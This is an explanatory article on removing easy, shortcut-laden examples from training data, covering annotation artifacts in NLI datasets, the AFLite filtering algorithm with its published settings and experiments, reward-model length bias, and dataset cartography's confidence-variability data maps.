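# Adversarial filtering and dataset cartography: removing easy examples from training data

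## Shortcuts in training data and the idea of removing easy examples

Adversarial filtering and dataset cartography are two methods for deciding which examples belong in a machine-learning model's training set. Both address the problem of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in a particular dataset but are not part of the task. A model can get many training examples right by using a shortcut, and if it sees enough of them, it may learn the shortcut instead of the task. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tests at length a filtering algorithm called AFLite, which repeatedly removes the examples that simple classifiers predict most reliably. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that plots examples by a model's confidence in them over the course of training, so that a researcher can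 pick which regions of the plot to train on.

### Annotation artifacts and the hypothesis-only test

Most of the early work used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral to a hypothesis. One premise in SNLI, the Stanford NLI dataset, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." One of its hypotheses, correctly labeled as a contradiction, is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A reader could make a good guess at that label without seeing the premise, because negation words are strong indicators of contradiction in SNLI.

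The reason is how SNLI was made. Crowd workers, people doing small paid tasks online, read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers settled on quick recipes. For entailment they dropped detail ("at least three people"), for neutral they added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and for contradiction they often just negated something. The resulting patterns are called annotation artifacts. Some probably come from the instructions, whose worked example used "animals outdoors" in its entailed sentence; "outdoors" and "animal" ended up among the words most indicative of entailment. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis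 has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

The standard way to measure these shortcuts is the hypothesis-only test. Researchers delete the premise from every example, train a classifier on what remains, and compare its accuracy with chance, which is about one third for three equally common labels. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI with a simple bag-of-words classifier. Le Bras and colleagues got 72.0% with RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model from 2019, which reached 92.6% when it was also given the premise. MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, is less affected, and the simple classifier got 53.9% on it.

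Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove these shortcuts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

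A high hypothesis-only score shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an Easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. They then tested three NLI models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. We would expect such a gap if the model relied on the same cues, but some of the Hard pairs may simply be harder inferences, so shortcut use may not explain the whole gap.

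### Why ordinary test accuracy can miss a shortcut

In-distribution test data come from the same collection as the training data, usually through a random split. Out-of-distribution test data are collected independently of the original dataset. The distinction matters because a random split copies the shortcut into the test set.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Testing on pictures with the original layout could not have revealed this,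 because classifying by location and classifying by shape give the same answers there.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found the NLI version. They suspected that models rely on three rules of thumb about word overlap:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it.

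All three rules fail on some sentences. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the rules give the right answer for only half the examples, and used it to test four models trained on MultiNLI. All four had scored well on MultiNLI's own test set. On the HANS examples where the rules give the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

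Both results can hold at once because of the makeup of MultiNLI's training data. The training set contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so a model that always applied the rule would be right on about 89% of them. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to learn more than the rule, and an in-distribution test set with similar proportions barely penalises it for relying on the rule.

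Current models are far more capable, but they still use the cues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of their above-chance performance various systems kept. Every system that answered without reasoning first kept 36–72% on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers were trying to fool strong models. Memorised test items could in principle explain this, so they also tested new pairs that no model could have seen. All eight large language models kept more of their performance on new pairs in MultiNLI's style (50–75%) than on new pairs without the best-known cues (37–57%). When they deleted function words such as "not" instead of nouns, all seven models tested kept more on the pairs without those cues. The eight models scored 93–98% on the intact versions of these cue-free pairs,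 so they can draw the inference when they have to, but a high MultiNLI score does not show whether a model did so or relied on cues.

### The datasets and test sets

Le Bras et al. and Swayamdipta et al. mostly filter one of four datasets, train a model on what remains, and test it on one of five out-of-distribution sets.

| Name | Contents | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | About 550,000 NLI training pairs, with photo captions as premises | Training |
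| MultiNLI | About 393,000 NLI training pairs from a similar writing process, with premises from many genres | Training |
| QNLI | Questions paired with sentences; the task is to say whether the sentence contains the answer. It derives from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset | Training |
| WinoGrande | Sentences with a blank and two candidate fillers; the choice takes common sense | Training |
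| HANS | 30,000 template-generated pairs, half of which break the word-overlap rules | Test for NLI models |
| NLI Diagnostics | Handcrafted pairs, grouped by the skill they call for, such as logic or world knowledge | Test for NLI models |
| Adversarial NLI | Three rounds of pairs from human writers trying to fool strong models | Test for NLI models |
| Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD passages with an added misleading sentence | Test for QNLI models |
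| WSC | The Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of expert-written pronoun puzzles | Test for WinoGrande models |

### The hypothesis behind filtering

One could try to fix each artifact by hand, for instance by adding contradictions without negation. Le Bras and colleagues object that this only reaches the biases that a dataset's designers can notice and list. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the most telling words are not very frequent, so the list would be long. Filtering replaces the list with a general criterion, which is how easy an example is for a model. The case for it is a chain of three claims:

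1. Easy examples carry shortcuts.
2. Models learn shortcuts first.
3. Removing the easy examples forces a model to learn the task.

All three are empirical, and the argument needs every one of them.

The hypothesis-only results make it plausible that easy examples carry shortcuts, but "easy" is a loose proxy for containing one. With three labels, a classifier guessing at random is right a third of the time, so some pairs in the Easy part of SNLI may contain no cue at all. Other pairs are easy because the inference is easy. For example, one premise describes a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand, and its hypothesis is "A man smiles." AFLite removed that pair from SNLI, although a model could plausibly label it correctly without using a shortcut.

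Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, traced which words drove the predictions of language-understanding models during training. The models learned the words most strongly tied to a label, largely function words and negations, within the first few iterations. They learned more informative words only gradually after that.

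LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small network. Each input in their setting is a list of $d$ numbers, all either +1 or −1. The true label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so neither of the two relevant numbers says anything about the label without the other. A third number, $x_3$, serves as the shortcut: it equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. Training then goes through two main phases:

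- The network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially fast and overtakes everything else.
- The network now classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. Their loss is close to zero, so they push the weights very little, learning slows down, and the true rule stays suppressed.

If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, the trained network is almost always right where the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong where it disagrees. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

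The theorem covers only nearly perfect shortcuts, and real artifacts are much weaker. For a fixed $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) similarly cites experiments in which ordinary training picks up the harder features as long as the shortcut is imperfect. So the claim that networks learn shortcuts first seems well supported, but whether they learn them instead of the task depends on how strong the shortcut is.

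This is also the best argument for removing easy examples. If a network learns a shortcut because it lowers the loss on the examples that fit it, then deleting many of those examples raises the share on which the shortcut fails, and the loss can only fall further if the network learns something else. Gururangan and colleagues considered this remedy in 2018 and had two doubts about it.

Removing easy examples can create a new shortcut. Suppose that 100 pairs contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions. If a filter deletes those 80, none of the remaining 20 is a contradiction, so "no" now perfectly predicts that the label is something else. AFLite trains new classifiers in each of its repeated rounds, so it has some chance of catching such a cue after creating it. Another concern is that easy examples teach real things. A hypothesis that calls a dog an "animal" is an artifact of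 how crowd workers write, but dogs are animals, and a model has to learn that somewhere. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance the artifacts across labels than to eliminate them.

### Preference pairs and reward models

The same questions come up in training chat models. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, a chosen one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The choice may come from human raters, upvotes on a website or another model. A reward model trains on many such pairs and learns to give any response a score $r(x, y)$. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly, so any feature the reward model wrongly rewards can end up in the language model's behaviour.

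The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. The probability that the chosen response wins is the logistic function of the reward gap:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

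The reward gap therefore plays the same role as the probability of the correct label in NLI. Easy pairs have a large positive gap and contribute almost nothing to further training, because the gradient at a gap of 4 is under 4% of its size at a gap of 0. Pairs with a large negative gap produce the largest gradients, which is useful if the reward model is wrong and harmful if the label is wrong.

In preference data, the standard shortcut is response length. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that always picking the longer response matches the label 56–63% of the time in three preference datasets. Length is harder to judge as a shortcut than "not" in SNLI, because the extra length may add information. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a criterion that partly avoids this problem. If two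 equally correct answers differ only in wordiness, a reward model that ranks one above an incorrect answer should rank the other above it too. All five reward models they tested failed this criterion, an older one by favouring wordy answers and several newer ones by penalising them.

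## How AFLite finds and removes predictable examples

AFLite is based on adversarial filtering, a way of selecting data so that a chosen model does badly on what remains, but it takes less computation. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used adversarial filtering to build a multiple-choice test of common sense. Most of AFLite's design is meant to fix problems that arose in that work.

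### Adversarial filtering in SWAG and HellaSwag

A SWAG question gives the start of a scene and asks what happens next. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys." The scenes and right endings come from consecutive video captions, but each question also needs three wrong endings. If crowd workers had written these, they would probably have left artifacts, as they did in SNLI. So Zellers and colleagues had a small language model write 1,023 candidate endings per scene, then searched this pool for endings that are hard to tell from the right one.

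The search keeps nine candidates per scene at any time and repeats four steps:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a testing part (20%).
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the testing part, find the generated endings that the classifier scores below the real one. These are the easy ones.
4. Swap two of the easy endings in each question for others from the pool that the classifier finds more convincing.

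The split changed every round, so the search eventually covered all the questions. The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its words and its probability under a language model. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the result and threw out generated endings that were gibberish or better than the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the best model tested got 59.2%.

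BERT, a large pretrained language model from 2018, soon closed that gap. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *HellaSwag* that it reached 86.7% on SWAG. It still got 74.8% when it saw the endings without the scene, and 60.4% when the words of those endings were also shuffled. A shuffled ending with no context offers little to reason from, so BERT must largely have learned to recognise machine-written text.

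To see why the filter had missed this, they ran it again with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's language model, accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. Swapping endings could not help, because BERT could recognise most of the candidate endings as machine-written. With endings from GPT, a stronger generator, accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

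The HellaSwag dataset was built by using GPT to generate wrong answers and BERT-Large to filter them. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. The filtering took a lot of computation because each round started again from the pretrained BERT-Large, fine-tuned it on the current data and tested it.

### WinoGrande and the switch to removing examples

In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite (short for "lightweight adversarial filtering") to avoid both problems. AFLite generates no text, so it cannot add a language model's traces to a dataset, and it does not retrain a large model in every round. It only deletes examples from a finished dataset, so it also works on datasets like SNLI, which have no pool of spare wrong answers. The drawback is that AFLite makes the dataset smaller, whereas SWAG's filter kept every question and changed its wrong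 answers.

WinoGrande is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose puzzles come in pairs known as twins. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. WinoGrande replaces the pronoun with a blank.

Crowd workers wrote the twins. To stop them from repeating themselves, Sakaguchi and colleagues made them include a word from a randomly assigned how-to article. Three other workers then checked each question. It passed if most of them chose the right answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the question could not be answered from the words next to the pronoun alone. Sakaguchi and colleagues then ran AFLite on the questions that passed.

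| Stage | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Written by crowd workers | about 77,000 |
| Valid after the checks | about 53,000 |
| Set aside to prepare AFLite's features | about 6,000 |
| Given to AFLite | about 47,000 |
| Left after AFLite | 12,282 |

AFLite removed roughly three quarters of the questions it received. Sakaguchi and colleagues released about 31,000 of the removed questions as extra training data, bringing the full dataset to 43,972 questions.

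One removed twin pair describes a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks, "because he found them exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can solve both by matching the positive word to the balls and the negative word to the blocks. This matching does not help with a pair that AFLite kept, in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one version and more in the other.

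The monkey example also shows why a list of telltale words would miss some shortcuts. Neither "exciting" nor "dull" points to the same answer everywhere, because the shortcut depends on whether the word matches the tone of another part of the sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with a filter based on word statistics, which kept only the twins whose individual words were weak predictors of the answer. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the questions with each answer along the main direction of variation in a model's features. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after the word-based filter and 0.12 after AFLite.

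This test somewhat favors AFLite, which used those same features to choose what to remove. In a more independent check, BERT and RoBERTa were given only the words around the blank and scored 51.9% and 50.0% on the filtered test set, where guessing gives 50%. But the crowd workers had already screened out questions that could be answered from those words alone, so the low scores are not entirely due to AFLite.

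AFLite also scores each twin separately and sometimes removes only one, so about a third of the questions left in the filtered set have no twin. This weakens the design, because the twins are meant to balance out associations between words and answers.

### What AFLite is trying to minimise

Le Bras and colleagues formally stated the goal of AFLite, which the WinoGrande paper had presented only as a procedure. Let $D$ be the full dataset, $S$ a subset of it, and $n$ the smallest subset size the dataset's designers will accept. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features of example $x$, a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes from its text, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be a family of classifiers, usually linear.

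Suppose we choose a random part $T$ of $S$, train a classifier on the rest of $S$, and measure its accuracy on $T$. The average of this accuracy over all choices of $T$ is the representation bias, $R(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M})$. The goal is the subset with the lowest value:

$$\min_{S \subset D,\; |S| \ge n} R(\Phi, S, \mathcal{M})$$

AFLite looks for a set of at least $n$ examples in which knowing the labels of some helps as little as possible in predicting the labels of the others. This is an in-distribution measure, so whether a low value leads to better out-of-distribution accuracy has to be tested separately.

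Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a dataset of realistic size. Even 100 examples have about $10^{29}$ subsets of size 50, and SNLI is thousands of times larger. Computing $R$ for even one subset means averaging over a huge number of ways to choose $T$.

Le Bras and colleagues make progress by rewriting $R$ as a sum over examples. Let $c_T(i)$ be 1 if the classifier trained without $T$ gets example $i$ right, and 0 if it gets it wrong. If $T$ always has the same size and every choice of it is equally likely, each example is in $T$ equally often, and

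$$R = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} c_T(i)\right] = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p(i), \qquad p(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_T(i) \mid i \in T\right]$$

Here $p(i)$ is the predictability score of example $i$, which is how often classifiers that did not train on it get it right. (The paper's derivation includes the factor $1/|S|$ in the score, but its algorithm leaves it out.) The representation bias $R$ is the average predictability score. If four examples have scores of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, then $R$ is 0.75.

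Deleting the highest-scoring examples doesn't necessarily give the best subset, because the classifiers then train on different data and the remaining scores generally change. In the toy case, deleting the example with a score of 1 would lower the average to 0.67 if the other scores stayed the same. But an example that shared a cue with the deleted one may become harder to predict, and some examples may become easier if the deletion left a new imbalance.

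AFLite deletes a batch of high-scoring examples, recomputes every score and repeats. This greedy heuristic isn't guaranteed to be near the optimum. Le Bras and colleagues describe alternatives, such as deleting one example at a time, choosing examples at random in proportion to their scores, or checking how each deletion would change the remaining scores. They left testing these to future work.

### The algorithm, step by step

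The procedure has two preparatory steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a small random sample of the dataset, then discard that sample. Le Bras and colleagues call this the warm-up model. For SNLI it was RoBERTa-large, and the sample was 10% of the training set.
2. Run every remaining example through the warm-up model once and store its embedding, the list of numbers in the last layer before the output. The model is now frozen, so these embeddings never change.

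The filtering itself then runs in rounds:

1. Split the remaining examples at random into $t$ training examples and a held-out part that contains all the others. Do this $m$ times.
2. For each split, train a linear classifier on the embeddings and labels of the $t$ training examples, and record its predictions for the held-out ones.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that are correct.
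4. Delete the $k$ examples with the highest scores, but only if their scores are at least $\tau$.
5. Stop if fewer than $k$ examples reached $\tau$ or if the dataset is down to its target size $n$. Otherwise start the next round.

A linear classifier scores each label by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight and adding the results, then picks the label with the highest score. It trains quickly because it has only a few thousand weights, while BERT-Large has more than 300 million.

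Scoring only held-out examples matters because a classifier can memorise its own training examples, even ones that have nothing in common with the rest of the data. A correct held-out prediction means that something the classifier learned from other examples also applied to this one. It may have learned a shortcut or a real skill, because the warm-up model processes both the premise and the hypothesis and has trained on thousands of labeled pairs. AFLite cannot distinguish the two, and changing the filtering model can change which examples it removes.

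The batch size $k$ limits how many examples AFLite removes based on one set of classifiers. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite to filter test sets and put no limit on how many examples a round could remove. With most of the 18 filtering models they tried, the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples. With a small $k$, AFLite retrains the classifiers before most removals, but it needs more rounds.

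The threshold $\tau$ stops the filtering when the classifiers can predict too few of the remaining examples at that rate, even if the dataset is still larger than $n$. This seems to have happened with WinoGrande, where the size limit was 10,000 questions and the filtered dataset has 12,282.

Published settings vary mostly with the size of the dataset:

| Dataset | Classifiers per round ($m$) | Training examples for each ($t$) | Most removed per round ($k$) | Threshold ($\tau$) |
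| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WinoGrande | 64 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.75 |
| QNLI | 64 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| MultiNLI | 64 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| SNLI | 64 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |

The notation here follows Le Bras and colleagues. The WinoGrande paper uses $n$ for the number of classifiers and $m$ for the number of training examples, so their notation is easy to confuse when reading both papers.

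A threshold of 0.75 is stricter on datasets with more labels. Chance is one half on WinoGrande and QNLI, which have two labels, and one third on SNLI and MultiNLI, which have three, so an example's score has to be further above chance on SNLI and MultiNLI before AFLite can remove it.

### Working through the SNLI settings

We did the calculations in this example ourselves, using the published settings. The warm-up model uses up 10% of SNLI's roughly 550,000 training pairs, which leaves about 495,000.

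In the first round, each of the 64 classifiers trains on 50,000 pairs and predicts the labels of the other 445,000. Each pair is therefore held out about 90% of the time and receives about 57 predictions. If 44 of the 57 are correct, the pair's score is 0.77, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so AFLite can remove it. If 42 are correct, the score is 0.74 and the pair stays for this round. AFLite removes at most 10,000 pairs in the round, starting with the highest scores, so the actual cutoff is higher than 0.75 when more than 10,000 pairs qualify.

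Le Bras and colleagues used these settings to cut SNLI to 92,000 pairs. Removing the other 403,000 or so pairs takes about 40 rounds and 2,600 linear classifiers. Deleting in batches saves a lot of computation, since deleting one pair at a time would take about 403,000 rounds and nearly 26 million classifiers.

The scores also get coarser as the dataset shrinks. Each classifier still trains on 50,000 pairs, so near the end, with 92,000 left, each split holds out fewer than half of them. A pair then gets about 29 predictions instead of 57, and one lucky prediction moves its score by more than three percentage points. Some late removals will therefore depend on which random splits a pair landed in.

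AFLite needs far less compute than HellaSwag's filtering method. It fine-tunes a large model once, on a tenth of the data, and computes each embedding once. HellaSwag's method fine-tuned BERT-Large in every round, so 40 rounds would have required 40 fine-tuning runs.

Le Bras and colleagues made two filtered versions of SNLI. The 92,000-pair version is a harder in-distribution benchmark. For their tests on out-of-distribution data, they stopped filtering earlier and kept 182,000 pairs, so that models would see more of the task in training.

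### A test with a planted shortcut

Nobody knows exactly which SNLI pairs contain shortcuts, which makes it hard to check whether AFLite removes the right ones. So Le Bras and colleagues also made artificial datasets in which they planted the shortcut themselves.

Each example is a point on a plane, and its label says which of two concentric circular regions it belongs to. No straight line can separate the regions, so a linear classifier cannot do the task from the coordinates. A support vector machine (SVM) with a suitable kernel can, because it can draw curved boundaries. Le Bras and colleagues then gave every point extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, these features came from a distribution specific to that class, which revealed the label. For the other 25%, they were random noise. A linear classifier could now do well using only the extra features.

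They made four such datasets, each with a different distance between the two regions, and ran AFLite with $m = 128$, $t = 100$, $k = 1$ and $\tau = 0.75$. They then trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and an SVM on each dataset before and after filtering. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

| Separation of the classes | Logistic regression, before → after | SVM, before → after |
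| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (widest) | 83.5% → 50.7% | 97.0% → 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% → 52.4% | 89.9% → 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% → 53.1% | 87.6% → 77.8% |
| 0.4 (narrowest) | 75.4% → 53.4% | 83.8% → 70.7% |

After filtering, logistic regression does barely better than guessing, while the SVM can still do the task. So AFLite made the planted shortcut nearly useless but left enough data to learn the real rule. The SVM lost 6 points of accuracy at the widest separation and 13 at the narrowest. Part of this loss probably comes from removing the shortcut, since the SVM could use the extra features too, and part may come from having fewer training examples.

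This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but the setup is about as favourable as possible. The filter's linear classifiers could use the shortcut but could not do the task itself, so every predictable point was predictable because of the shortcut. Embeddings from a fine-tuned RoBERTa don't separate the shortcut from the task this cleanly.

### How much the repetition adds

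The repeated rounds are the most laborious part of AFLite. To test whether they improve the filtering, Le Bras and colleagues compared the full algorithm with a simpler version that trains a single model, ranks the SNLI pairs by predictability, and removes the most predictable ones all at once. Both versions kept 92,000 pairs. The researchers then trained RoBERTa-large on each filtered dataset and measured its in-distribution accuracy.

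| Training data | RoBERTa-large accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full SNLI | 92.6% |
| Random 92,000 pairs | 88.3% |
| 92,000 pairs after a single pass | 72.1% |
| 92,000 pairs after AFLite | 62.6% |

Lower accuracy is better here because the goal is to make labels hard to predict from other examples in the same dataset. Based on the random subset, having less data accounts for only about 4 points of the drop. Compared with that subset, the single pass lowers accuracy by 16 points and AFLite by 26, so one pass achieves a bit over 60% of AFLite's effect.

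The remaining 10 points fit the idea that removing examples changes which others are predictable, and that later rounds remove examples that the first round missed or made predictable. But AFLite differs from the simpler version both in its number of rounds and in its use of 64 classifiers per round, and averaging scores over many classifiers makes them less noisy. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each difference, or whether the harder dataset is better to train on.

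### Later versions of the same loop

Researchers still use AFLite's loop, mainly to clean up benchmarks. Their changes mostly concern which information the filter can use.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, applied this kind of filtering to tests in which a model answers questions about images or videos. Their filter scores each question by how predictable its answer is without the image or video. Like AFLite, it deletes the highest-scoring questions in batches and recomputes the scores after each batch. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning about videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", so such a filter can predict many of the answers without the video.

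Brown and colleagues judged the result by comparing a fine-tuned model's scores with and without the video. The gap was 12.4 points on the original benchmark. It grew to 14.1–14.7 points when they ran the loop separately within each question type and removed 54% of the questions, but stayed at 12.2–12.4 when they removed the same number at random. Filters they wrote by hand for each question type increased the gap to 16.7 points. The loop did barely better than random removal when they ranked all multiple-choice questions in one pool and all numerical questions in another, and removed about a fifth of the benchmark. So the gain depends a good deal on the filter's setup.

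In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for targeted filters in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its current version pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. The true answers contain far more negation, so a classifier can often pick them out without seeing the question. Using only six surface features of the answers, mostly related to negation, hedging and length, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.715. The AUC is the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so chance is 0.5.

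They then ran AFLite with 64 classifiers per round on frozen embeddings of the answers, removing 10 pairs at a time. With 476 pairs left, the AUC was 0.603, so AFLite had removed about half of the classifier's advantage over chance. Random removal left it at 0.715. Their own method, which removes the pairs that most reinforce the six surface cues, lowered it to 0.528 with the same number of pairs left. The comparison favours their method because it filters on the same features that the test measures, and a cue outside those six could remain in the data.

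## How data maps sort examples into easy, ambiguous and hard to learn

AFLite gives each example one score, using small classifiers that did not train on it. Dataset cartography instead uses an ordinary training run, in which a model makes several full passes, or epochs, through the training set. After each epoch, researchers can check the probability the model gives to each example's recorded label. This probability is near 1 from the start for some examples, stays low for others, and changes a lot during training for the rest. Swayamdipta and colleagues reduce each example's sequence of probabilities to two numbers, which are its coordinates on a data map.

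### Confidence, variability and correctness

Let $p_i^{(e)}$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of example $i$ at the end of epoch $e$, and let $E$ be the number of epochs. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_i^{(e)}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i^{(e)} - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2}$$

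A third measure, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the recorded label is the model's top prediction:

$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{\text{number of epochs in which the model predicts the recorded label}}{E}$$

Correctness has only $E + 1$ possible values, so it is coarser than confidence. All three measures use the recorded label, even if it is wrong. If the model gives high probability to a label other than the recorded one in every epoch, the example has low confidence.

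One training run yields all three measures, because they summarise the same predictions. Measuring exactly at the end of each epoch requires an extra prediction pass over the data, which takes much less computation than an epoch of training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for six epochs on SNLI and WinoGrande and for five on MultiNLI and QNLI, so each point on their maps summarises only five or six probabilities.

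Here are three invented examples from a task with two labels:

| Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 5/5 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.35, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 3/5 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0/5 | Hard-to-learn |

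The probabilities in the second row add up to 2.70, which gives a mean of 0.54. Their distances from the mean are −0.34, 0.16, −0.19, 0.31 and 0.06. The squares of these distances average 0.055, and the square root of that is 0.24.

Neither coordinate depends on the order of the epochs. If the second example's probabilities had risen steadily (0.20, 0.35, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85), it would be at the same point on the map. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe ambiguous examples as ones whose probabilities fluctuate, but the ambiguous region also includes examples that the model learns steadily and late.

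### Why the map is bell-shaped

A data map usually has variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Easy-to-learn examples are at the top left, hard-to-learn ones at the bottom left and ambiguous ones on the right. The points form a bell lying on its side, partly because confidence is a mean of probabilities and variability is their standard deviation, which must be small when the mean is close to 0 or 1.

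Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Cartographer*, include a short proof. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the mean of the squared probabilities cannot exceed the mean of the probabilities, $\hat{\mu}$. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 \le \hat{\mu} - \hat{\mu}^2 = \hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu}), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \hat{\sigma} \le \sqrt{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})}$$

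Variability can be at most 0.5 when confidence is 0.5, and at most 0.22 when confidence is 0.05. By the same limit, an example with a variability of 0.4 must have a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8. The top right and bottom right corners of every data map are therefore empty.

The bound does not explain the whole shape, because it allows an example to have a probability of 0.5 in every epoch, which would put it halfway up the left edge. How many examples end up there depends on the model and the data. QNLI's map has fewer of them than the other three maps. SNLI maps from weaker models, such as a bag-of-words classifier, are less curved and more spread out, possibly because these models cannot fit the training data as closely.

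### The SNLI and WinoGrande maps

Most SNLI examples are in the easy-to-learn region, and a much smaller group is hard to learn. WinoGrande's map has a similar shape but far fewer points in the hard-to-learn corner. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that this is because WinoGrande's makers checked its labels more rigorously. These are WinoGrande questions from each region:

- **Easy-to-learn:** "We enjoyed the meeting tonight but not the play as the ___ was rather dull." The recorded answer is the play.
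- **Ambiguous:** A dog approaches Leslie but flees from Lawrence, and the question is which of them "had soap for the dog to take a bath." The recorded answer is Lawrence, which makes sense if the dog dislikes baths.
- **Hard-to-learn:** "Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because ___ managed their fortune poorly." The recorded answer is Joel, which is wrong.

Wrong labels are common in the hard-to-learn region, which also contains questions with two plausible answers. The ambiguous region has wrong labels too. In one question there, Kayla dated many more people at once than Betty, but the recorded answer is that Kayla was the one in an exclusive relationship.

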